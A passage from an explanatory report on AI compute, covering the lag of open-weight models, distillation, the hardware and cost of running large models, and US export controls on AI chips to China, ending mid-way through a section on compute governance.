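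Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a rough test of the formula. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026, almost a year after Grok 4, and trained it with about 50 times less compute. The leading models of mid-2026 probably took more compute than Grok 4, so the formula suggests that LongCat-2.0 would trail them by at least 14 to 17 months. But in Meituan's own tests of software repair, it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only months earlier, though it was behind newer Claude models.

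This is weak evidence about the general lag of open-weight models, but it fits MIRI's finding that catching up takes less compute than the usual estimates suggest. Followers can read published research, they know a given level is possible, and they can train on stronger models' output. Meituan may also have better methods than the formula assumes, or the leaders may have used less compute than their spending suggests. Even among the leaders, compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Grok 4 has one of the largest compute estimates of any released model, but it only ties with OpenAI's o3 on the Rosetta Stone scale.

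Pilz and colleagues also describe cases where followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them brings almost no benefit. An older or smaller AI model may be good enough for someone who needs it for one fixed task. A leader can also give away its advantage by publishing a model's parameters.

But the leaders may pull further ahead if they keep new methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019, but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff changing jobs, and other companies making the same discoveries.

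### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute used for BERT. But Google had to train BERT first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's training compute.

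Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, which learned partly from texts by DeepSeek-R1, is a more recent case. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, so R1 also uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If R1 had written all 200 billion tokens of INTELLECT-3's training examples, this would have taken

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP,

less than half a percent of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. A student can therefore learn from an expensive model for a tiny part of what it cost to create.

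This is probably one reason catching up is so much faster than progress at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that better methods make models of a given quality about three times cheaper to run each year, but attributes most of this to distillation from stronger models. If so, progress in small models depends partly on other developers continuing to build large ones.

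A model trained with little compute therefore doesn't show that larger training runs are unnecessary if it learned from a teacher model trained with much more. To show that, a developer would have to reach the same level without the teacher's output, or include the teacher's training compute in the total. But learning from a teacher doesn't prove that the student needed one, since it might have reached the same level with better human-written data or more reinforcement learning, for example.

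For a developer with old or limited hardware, the origin of the teacher may not matter. If a strong model can be downloaded or queried, training on its output can replace much of the compute that was needed to build it. This helps most with abilities the teacher already has. To go beyond the teacher, the student's developer needs something else, such as the reinforcement learning that Prime Intellect used after training on the copied examples.

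## What does it take to run a Claude-level model?

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that matches Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) on one broad measure. It fits in the memory of three servers, each with eight A100s. A single gaming card can hold only much smaller models, which trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months in 2025. Companies still serve their models from datacentres, mainly because sharing the hardware among many users makes each answer much cheaper.

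### A stand-in for Claude

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights or parameter count, so outsiders can't calculate what it takes to run Claude. The best substitute is an open-weight model of known size and similar ability. In November 2026 the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can download it from Hugging Face. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

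How close Kimi comes to Claude depends on the test. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases its Intelligence Index on nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Kimi scored 46 in October, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's top model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The gap is much smaller on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Arena scores below, from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), imply that voters would prefer Fable 5.2 to Kimi only about 53% of the time.

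| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 46 | 65 (Fable 5.2), 58 (Opus 5.5), 36 (Haiku 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 65.7% | 66.4% (Opus 5.5) |
| HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 37% | 68% (Opus 5.5) |
| Arena votes | 1,483 | 1,502 (Fable 5.2) |

The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the new version of the Intelligence Index, compared with 3 on the previous version. The new version gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The gap may have grown because developers of open-weight models tuned them more closely to public tests, but the new tests are also harder, which could widen the gap by itself.

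The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the gap as a time lag, using another Artificial Analysis index that can compare models from different dates. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Kimi matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Most other major open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a fair stand-in for the Claude of September 2026 on some kinds of work, but it does not match the Claude of November on either index.

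### Memory size and memory speed

A machine needs enough memory to hold all of the model's parameters. The speed of that memory limits how fast the chips can read the active parameters for each token.

Take a model the size of LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 48 billion of them active. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the memory needed is

1.6 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 800 GB,

and the data to read for each token is

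48 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 24 GB.

With memory that delivers 800 gigabytes per second, one user gets at most

800 / 24 ≈ 33 tokens per second.

That is faster than people read. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 800 gigabytes for every token, so it would produce only one token per second. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1.4 terabytes of memory and reads 52 gigabytes per token, so its limit on the same hardware is about 15 tokens per second. Some systems exceed this limit by using a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them all at once.

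Training the 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take 32 times as much memory, about 26 terabytes.

The context, which is all the text the model is working with, also takes up memory. For each token in the context, the chips store numbers from every layer to avoid recalculating them. For a model small enough for a gaming card, Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens. It notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in an average answer, which would take about 16 gigabytes. At that rate, a single conversation that used all of the million tokens Kimi accepts would need about 870 gigabytes.

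Newer designs need much less. Kimi combines two kinds of layer that handle long contexts with fewer resources, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026). Its linear attention layers keep a summary of fixed size, and its sparse attention layers look up only selected parts of the earlier text. These savings also speed up generation, because the context adds to the data read for each token. In the example above, an extra 24 gigabytes per token would halve the speed to about 17 tokens per second.

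### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Quantisation, the rounding that low-communication training uses to shrink updates, also shrinks finished models. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts Kimi from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4. In practice, a 4-bit model takes slightly more than half a byte per parameter, because it also stores a scaling factor for each group of parameters. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes.

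Rounding can make a model worse. Moonshot publishes Kimi's experts in a 4-bit format, as IT之家's *Day-0 支持* describes, so Moonshot's benchmark scores presumably already reflect most of the loss in quality. Users can round further to save more memory, but Epoch AI warns that this tends to reduce quality significantly.

A chip can benefit from storing a model at 4 bits even if it lacks fast 4-bit arithmetic. Moore Threads runs Kimi on its MTT S5000 cards by keeping the experts in memory at 4 bits and converting them to 8 bits for the calculation. An A100 or V100 can convert them to 16 bits instead. The arithmetic is no faster than before, but the chip reads only a quarter as much data.

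### What fits on a gaming card

The Nvidia RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI calculates that this is enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters:

21.6 GB (parameters) + 7.1 GB (context) + 2.1 GB (software) = 30.8 GB.

The limit for the older RTX 4090 is 27 billion. Epoch took the best open-weight models under these limits and compared their scores over time with those of the best models of any size. On average, the small models reached a given score this much later:

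| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes) | 12.4 months |

Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, for example, came out in July 2025, five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 53 on the version of the Intelligence Index used at the time, compared with 47 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on GPQA-Diamond, it answered 71% of the questions correctly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 79% correctly.

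The real lag is probably longer than Epoch AI's averages. Epoch notes that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Epoch's scores come from leaderboards and developers, many of which probably tested the models at higher precision than 4 bits. The 8,000-token context is also short for a reasoning model. With 20,000 tokens, the same calculation leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

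Epoch's data end in August 2025, and later results look less favourable for gaming cards. In late October 2026, the highest-scoring model with downloadable parameters got 32 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for simple, high-volume work, scored 36, so no model that fits on a gaming card could have matched even Haiku on that index. A week later, Kimi K3.1 Pro raised the record for downloadable models to 46, but its parameters would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s.

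### Desktop computers, older chips and Chinese chips

Larger models need several machines or chips. The table below uses the 1.6-trillion-parameter example and assumes the chips split the model by layer. Only one chip then works on a given token at a time, so the limit for one user depends on a single chip's memory speed. The last column divides the rents quoted earlier by that memory speed.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Chips needed for 800 GB | Limit for one user (tokens per second) | Rent per million GB read |
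|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 32 | 900 | 25 | 38 | $0.31 |
| A100 (2020) | 80 | 2,040 | 10 | 85 | $0.26 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 3,350 | 10 | 140 | $0.33 |
| B200 (2024) | 180 | 8,000 | 5 | 330 | $0.28 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 | 1,790 | 25 | 75 | n/a |

Older chips compare much better for running a model than for training one. A training run costs more than twice as much on rented V100s as on B200s, but reading the same amount of data costs only about 10% more on V100s, and slightly less on A100s, than on B200s. This helps explain why A100s still rent well six years after their release. The main drawbacks of older chips are that each user gets slower answers and a large model needs more chips and more links between them.

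Enthusiasts also connect desktop computers to run one model. In *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter about running AI at home, ailocal puts the usual limit for one machine at 128 gigabytes of memory and expects it to last at least until the end of 2026. Seven such computers could hold the 1.6-trillion-parameter model and eleven could hold Kimi, with little room for context. If each computer holds some of the model's layers, adding computers adds memory but doesn't speed up any single answer.

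Tensor parallelism raises the limit for one user because the chips read their parts of each layer at the same time, but it needs fast links, as in training. In *MixServe*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured communication time with DeepSeek-R1 on four Huawei servers of eight Ascend chips each. Communication took little time within one server but far more once the work involved a second. Their system, which exchanges data within and between servers at the same time, produced 5–50% more text per second than existing systems.

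Chinese chips can run even the largest open-weight models. Huawei says that several of its Ascend systems could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release, and Moore Threads says the same of its own cards. Neither announcement gives a speed, so neither shows that the model runs fast or cheaply on these chips.

### Why companies serve models from datacentres

An AI chip serving one user leaves most of its computing capacity idle. An A100 can perform about 150 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but generating a token with 4-bit parameters takes only 4 operations per byte. Batching uses more of that capacity by generating tokens for many users together, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. In a dense model, nearly 40 users can share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit on speed.

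A mixture-of-experts model needs many more users to get the full benefit, because different tokens go to different experts. In the 1.6-trillion-parameter example, each token uses about 3% of the parameters, so a thousand users must be generating text at once for an expert to receive about 30 tokens at a time. A home user must buy memory for all the experts, though nearly all of them are idle at any moment, while a busy datacentre keeps them all in use.

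Speed also matters more as models take on longer tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 generates about 103 tokens per second and takes 44 minutes on average to complete a task in the Intelligence Index. If it spends most of that time generating tokens, a machine producing 15 tokens per second would need about five hours. Having the model think less saves time but lowers the score. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much.

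Some tasks also need many copies of a model at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies to write an operating system in eight days. If each copy spent a tenth of its time writing at 103 tokens per second, they wrote about 7 billion tokens in total. A home machine producing 33 tokens per second would take nearly seven years to write that many.

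### The cost of a million tokens

Suppose that 32 rented A100s run the 1.6-trillion-parameter model for 1,000 users, each with 1 gigabyte of context. For every round of tokens, each chip reads 25 gigabytes of parameters and 31 gigabytes of context, which takes about 28 milliseconds. Each user gets 36 tokens per second, and the chips together produce about 130 million tokens per hour. At $1.94 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost

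32 × $1.94 / 130 ≈ $0.48.

Sixteen A100s, which together rent for $31 an hour, could serve one user. At 82 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost about $106. Even if the eight chips in each server shared every layer without delay, a million tokens would still cost about $13. All these figures are best cases that ignore communication and idle time.

A gaming card at home runs a much smaller model. An RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model with a full 8,000-token context can produce at most about 73 tokens per second, or nearly 7 billion tokens in three years of constant use. If the card costs $2,500, its price comes to $0.36 per million tokens. Electricity adds about $0.44, at 575 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. For someone who uses the card one hour a day, the total rises to about $9 per million tokens.

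| Model | Where it runs | Price or cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | datacentre | $40 (price) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | datacentre | $10 (price) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | datacentre | $0.60 (price) |
| 1.6 trillion parameters | 32 rented A100s, 1,000 users | $0.48 (calculated) |
| 1.6 trillion parameters | 16 rented A100s, one user | $13–106 (calculated) |
| 32 billion parameters | own RTX 5090, constant use | $0.80 (calculated) |
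| 32 billion parameters | own RTX 5090, one hour a day | $9 (calculated) |

The prices in the first three rows come from IT之家's November list and include any profit the companies make. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shared the top Intelligence Index score among downloadable models in October, yet it costs less per token than running a weaker model on a home card in constant use. Somebody who already owns the card pays only for electricity, which costs slightly less than DeepSeek's price, and may also value the privacy.

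Anthropic's other prices for Fable 5.2 fit the economics of batching. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the company charges half as much for requests that can wait, and twice as much for answers up to 2.5 times as fast. Requests that can wait help fill large batches, and faster answers usually require smaller batches. Prices also depend on what customers will pay, so they are only indirect evidence of Anthropic's costs.

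*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year because of better hardware, better methods and market forces. The newest model can still cost more to use than its predecessor. Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, but the average cost of an Intelligence Index task rose from $13.04 to $26.54, apparently because the new model uses far more tokens.

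## Do chip export controls still limit frontier training?

US export controls probably still limit how large a model Chinese companies can train and how soon they can finish it. The controls no longer prevent those companies from training large models, since runs on Chinese chips have reached about half of GPT-4's training compute. But to finish a run of Grok 4's estimated size in 100 days, Meituan would need about 870,000 of the chips it used for LongCat-2.0, while a company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's products would need 146,000 H100s or 64,000 B200s.

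The evidence became harder to interpret in 2026, when the US government approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China and the Chinese government then kept most of those chips out of the mainland.

### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It argued that China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

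The main measure in the rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = speed in TFLOP/s × length of the numbers in bits.

Multiplying by the bit length cancels out the extra speed that chips gain from shorter numbers. An A100 does 312 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice as many operations with 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 4,992. A chipmaker therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by choosing a different format. Since 2023, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has been in the strictest category if its maker designed or marketed it for datacentres. The A100 is only 4% above that threshold.

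| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Sale to China under the rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | no licence needed on account of its speed |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | licence needed, decided case by case |
| H100 (2022) and H200 | 989 | 15,800 | licence needed, decided case by case |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | licence needed, normally refused |

The 2022 version also looked at how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, the chip with slower links that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. In October 2023 the bureau dropped link speed as a measure and added performance density, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones:

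performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres.

Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 into four separate chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below the threshold for TPP alone, but the same density as the whole chip, about 19. Each would therefore remain in the strictest category under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which includes datacentre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A milder category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

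The V100 falls outside both categories, with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5. Somebody in China who wanted to repeat a GPT-4-sized run on 49,000 V100s would have trouble finding them, but the controls would not block the purchase because of the chip's speed.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also stayed just within the export limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. Its low TPP made it slow at training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at inference. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer.

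The 2023 rule also exempts gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800. Exporters of faster gaming cards must notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object. China can therefore still legally buy many consumer cards, though their small memories and slow links make them poorly suited to frontier training.

### Factories and memory

Limits on chip sales achieve less if China can make equivalent chips itself, so the bureau also restricts the machines that make them. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) reports the bureau's view that, with few exceptions, chipmakers use the machines added to the controls in 2023 only for advanced processors, meaning those made with 16/14-nanometre technology or finer, or with transistors that stand up from the chip's surface instead of lying flat.

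In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the rule's stated purpose as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and according to Holland & Knight (2024), the rule also updated the definition of advanced DRAM. That definition helps decide which factories fall under the equipment controls, so the restrictions apply both to finished HBM and to the means of making it.

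A Chinese company could still design a chip and order it from a factory abroad. TechInsights found TSMC-made dies in Huawei's 910C, which shows that foreign production had helped Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) added checks for chip factories and packaging companies, which must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted datacentre chip unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule reduced the ways they can do so.

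### The H200 goes on sale

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Where the bureau had normally refused a licence, it would now judge each application separately, provided that the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits. An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

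- It may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers for use at home.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory has to test the chips in the United States before they leave, though it may test a sample from each batch.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

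The bureau kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' datacentres outside China. Alibaba could therefore apply to install H200s in Hangzhou but could expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

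Even 10,000 H200s are a substantial addition. If they ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, they would do

10,000 × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ = 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s,

about as much as Meituan's whole cluster of 50,000 chips. In 100 days at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4's and about a fifteenth of Grok 4's. All 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong, if one owner could connect them, would finish a run of Grok 4's size in 24 days.

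Reuters' figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the H100's average price of about $25,000, that would pay for roughly 100,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth about $15 billion. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the sales total also includes other chips of the same generation. If Reuters' number is right, Nvidia must have sold most of those chips earlier or not yet counted them as sales.

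On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

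Nvidia could have stopped shipping H200 chips to China because of political pressure in Washington, or because it has a large stock of chips that Beijing won't let in. Stopping costs Nvidia little. Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit* reports that the company forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter without any datacentre chips for China. That is over fifty times the licensed sales of the previous quarter.

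### Renting chips in other countries

A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent time on one abroad. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips going to Chinese-owned datacentres anywhere in the world, but it did not explicitly mention Chinese customers of other companies' datacentres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Companies there built datacentres to sell computing to China, and some of the chips probably went on to China.

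The Biden administration tried to widen the controls in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For the next year and a half, renting chips abroad appeared to be legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a datacentre that gives companies from China, or other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Datacentres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

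The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

In 100 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek-V3's training compute and about 1/190 of Grok 4's. A frontier pretraining run far exceeds the limit, but some useful work fits below it. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 H200s, totalling about 8 million TPP. A Chinese company could rent a cluster of that size to run reinforcement learning on a published model without triggering the new requirement.

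To stop customers getting round the limit by renting from several datacentres at once, the rule adds up the capacity of linked datacentres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. It is unclear whether that covers sites with different owners that a customer links through low-communication training. Ten such sites, each just below the limit, could together supply slightly more compute in 100 days than GPT-4's training used, before any loss from splitting the run.

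Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the licence requirement also applies when somebody uses rented chips to train or supply a model for a restricted company. The requirement can apply to chips installed years ago if their owner takes on new customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

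The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to make smuggling harder. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The legal basis is open to dispute. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had backed a bill in Congress that would have given it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. The rule's text gives this claim limited support, because its example is a Chinese cloud provider with servers abroad, not a Chinese customer renting from another company's cloud.

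### Why the controls may still bind

Officials who defend the controls mostly claim that the controls delay China, not that they make any particular training run impossible. A single large model trained on Huawei chips is therefore weak evidence against that claim. Better evidence would be how many such runs Chinese companies can make, how large the runs are, and how many chips are left for experiments and for serving customers.

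By rated speed, Meituan's 50,000 chips equal roughly 18,000 H100s, compared with about 300,000 H100-equivalents at each of the largest single sites at the end of 2025 and 15.7 million worldwide, some of them in China. China's total is much less certain than America's because it also includes domestic chips, Nvidia chips that companies bought before the export rules, smuggled chips and rented capacity, and especially because smugglers and their customers have good reason to keep quiet.

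Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. The known clusters show that Chinese companies can obtain tens of thousands of domestic chips for one project, but they don't show how many chips Chinese factories could make without foreign dies and memory.

Memory makes the problem worse, because slow chips need more of it for the same work. If Meituan's chips have 64 gigabytes each, a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days would take

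870,000 × 64 GB ≈ 56 million GB

of HBM. The 146,000 H100s that could do the same run have about 12 million. A country with weaker processors therefore needs nearly five times as much of a component that it also struggles to make. Better software would help. If Meituan doubled its utilisation, it would need half as many chips and half as much memory, but still more than twice as much as the H100s.

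Chinese companies' choices are perhaps the best evidence that the controls hurt them. They bought H200s while their government was urging them to use domestic chips, and they rented Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek reportedly kept training on Nvidia chips after its difficulties with Ascend chips. Chinese companies would have had much less reason to use Nvidia chips if enough good domestic ones had been available.

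The officials who hold this view wrote the rules and would like them to look effective. They also disagree among themselves. AzerNEWS's *Nvidia halts shipments of H200 AI chips to China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to tighten the controls enough, and that Trump rejected the accusation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote-access rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

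Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better methods help the leaders too. Their argument is about compute in general, so it supports the logic of export controls but not any estimate of how well they work.

### Why they may be failing

LongCat-2.0, openPangu 2.0 Pro and Xing4.1-Preview show that several Chinese organisations can now train large models on domestic chips. This weakens any policy that relies on Chinese engineers being unable to use those chips. However, Huawei and its customers have an interest in presenting the runs as proof of independence.

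Huang objected that the controls protect Huawei from competition. He argued for years that domestic chipmakers would gain if Nvidia left China, and he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He was not neutral, since Nvidia stood to earn billions from the sales, but his argument has some support. Meituan and iFlytek began adapting their software to Chinese chips in 2023, the year after the first controls. Much of that work, such as fast operators and fault handling, will benefit later users of the same chips.

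The H200 episode fits his argument less well. When the United States offered China a much better chip than the H20, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry. Within days of Trump's announcement in December 2025, his adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). American sales can't hold back Huawei if the Chinese government won't allow them. But four years of controls may be one reason Beijing no longer wants to rely on Nvidia.

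Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, took a position between Huang's and that of the controls' strongest supporters. He said in a press release that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). He was also defending the president's decision. Critics in Washington replied that the chips could help China's military and its AI companies.

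Rented and smuggled chips could undo much of what the controls achieve. The size of this trade is uncertain. A Chinese company would need 64,000 B200s to complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 100 days, which is about 2% of the Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Even a small share of Nvidia's shipments could therefore supply one large run if the chips ended up with a single owner. But smuggled chips are more likely to arrive in small lots, which are better suited to inference and experiments.

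Better methods also reduce the effect of a shortage. Using the formula for a follower's delay, with compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute is

ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years

behind, or about ten months. If its compute grows only threefold a year, the gap in compute widens from 10-fold to 46-fold after three years, and the delay grows to 17 months. A large disadvantage in chips can thus produce quite a modest delay in capabilities, and the delay could be shorter still if the follower learns from the leader's models.

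### Telling delay from failure

The controls are working if they make Chinese developers reach each level of capability later than they would have with free access to chips. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but some developments would be evidence for or against a delay.

| Argument | Would suggest delay | Would suggest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies train large models on domestic chips | their largest runs grow more slowly than the leaders' | their largest runs catch up with the leaders' |
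| Chip factories and HBM limit Chinese output | new Ascend chips still contain foreign dies or memory, or remain scarce | clusters of several hundred thousand chips contain only Chinese parts |
| Controls stimulate Chinese industry | companies still choose Nvidia when both governments allow it | companies with a free choice buy Chinese chips |
| Renting and smuggling fill the gap | Chinese runs shrink or stall after February 2027 | they keep growing on foreign chips despite the new rule |
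| Better methods make up for fewer chips | developers without foreign chips fall further behind | those developers keep pace without learning from stronger models |

Outsiders can measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, now only a few months on average, but that lag reflects all of these effects together. A Chinese model may be close to the frontier because its developer used Nvidia chips, as DeepSeek reportedly did for V4-Pro's pretraining, or trained it on the output of American models. A short lag would then be little evidence of what Chinese chips can do.

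Beijing's import policy could provide a better test. If it releases the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong and Chinese training runs become much larger within a year, a shortage of chips was probably limiting them. If companies instead use the H200s mainly to serve customers, and training runs grow no faster than before, money, data or engineering may have been the tighter limit.

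## Can rules based on compute and datacentres still work?

Rules based on compute can still cover the developers of the most capable models, because each frontier training run takes tens of thousands of current chips and as much power as a town. These rules are much less effective at keeping a particular level of capability out of reach, because the compute needed for that level falls every year and regulators have to track smaller and smaller clusters.

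### The argument for governing compute

A government could try to control AI through data, algorithms, skilled people or chips. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall them once they are public. Chips are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base the case for compute rules on four properties:

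- Large clusters are detectable, since they need thousands of chips, big buildings, cooling and a lot of power.
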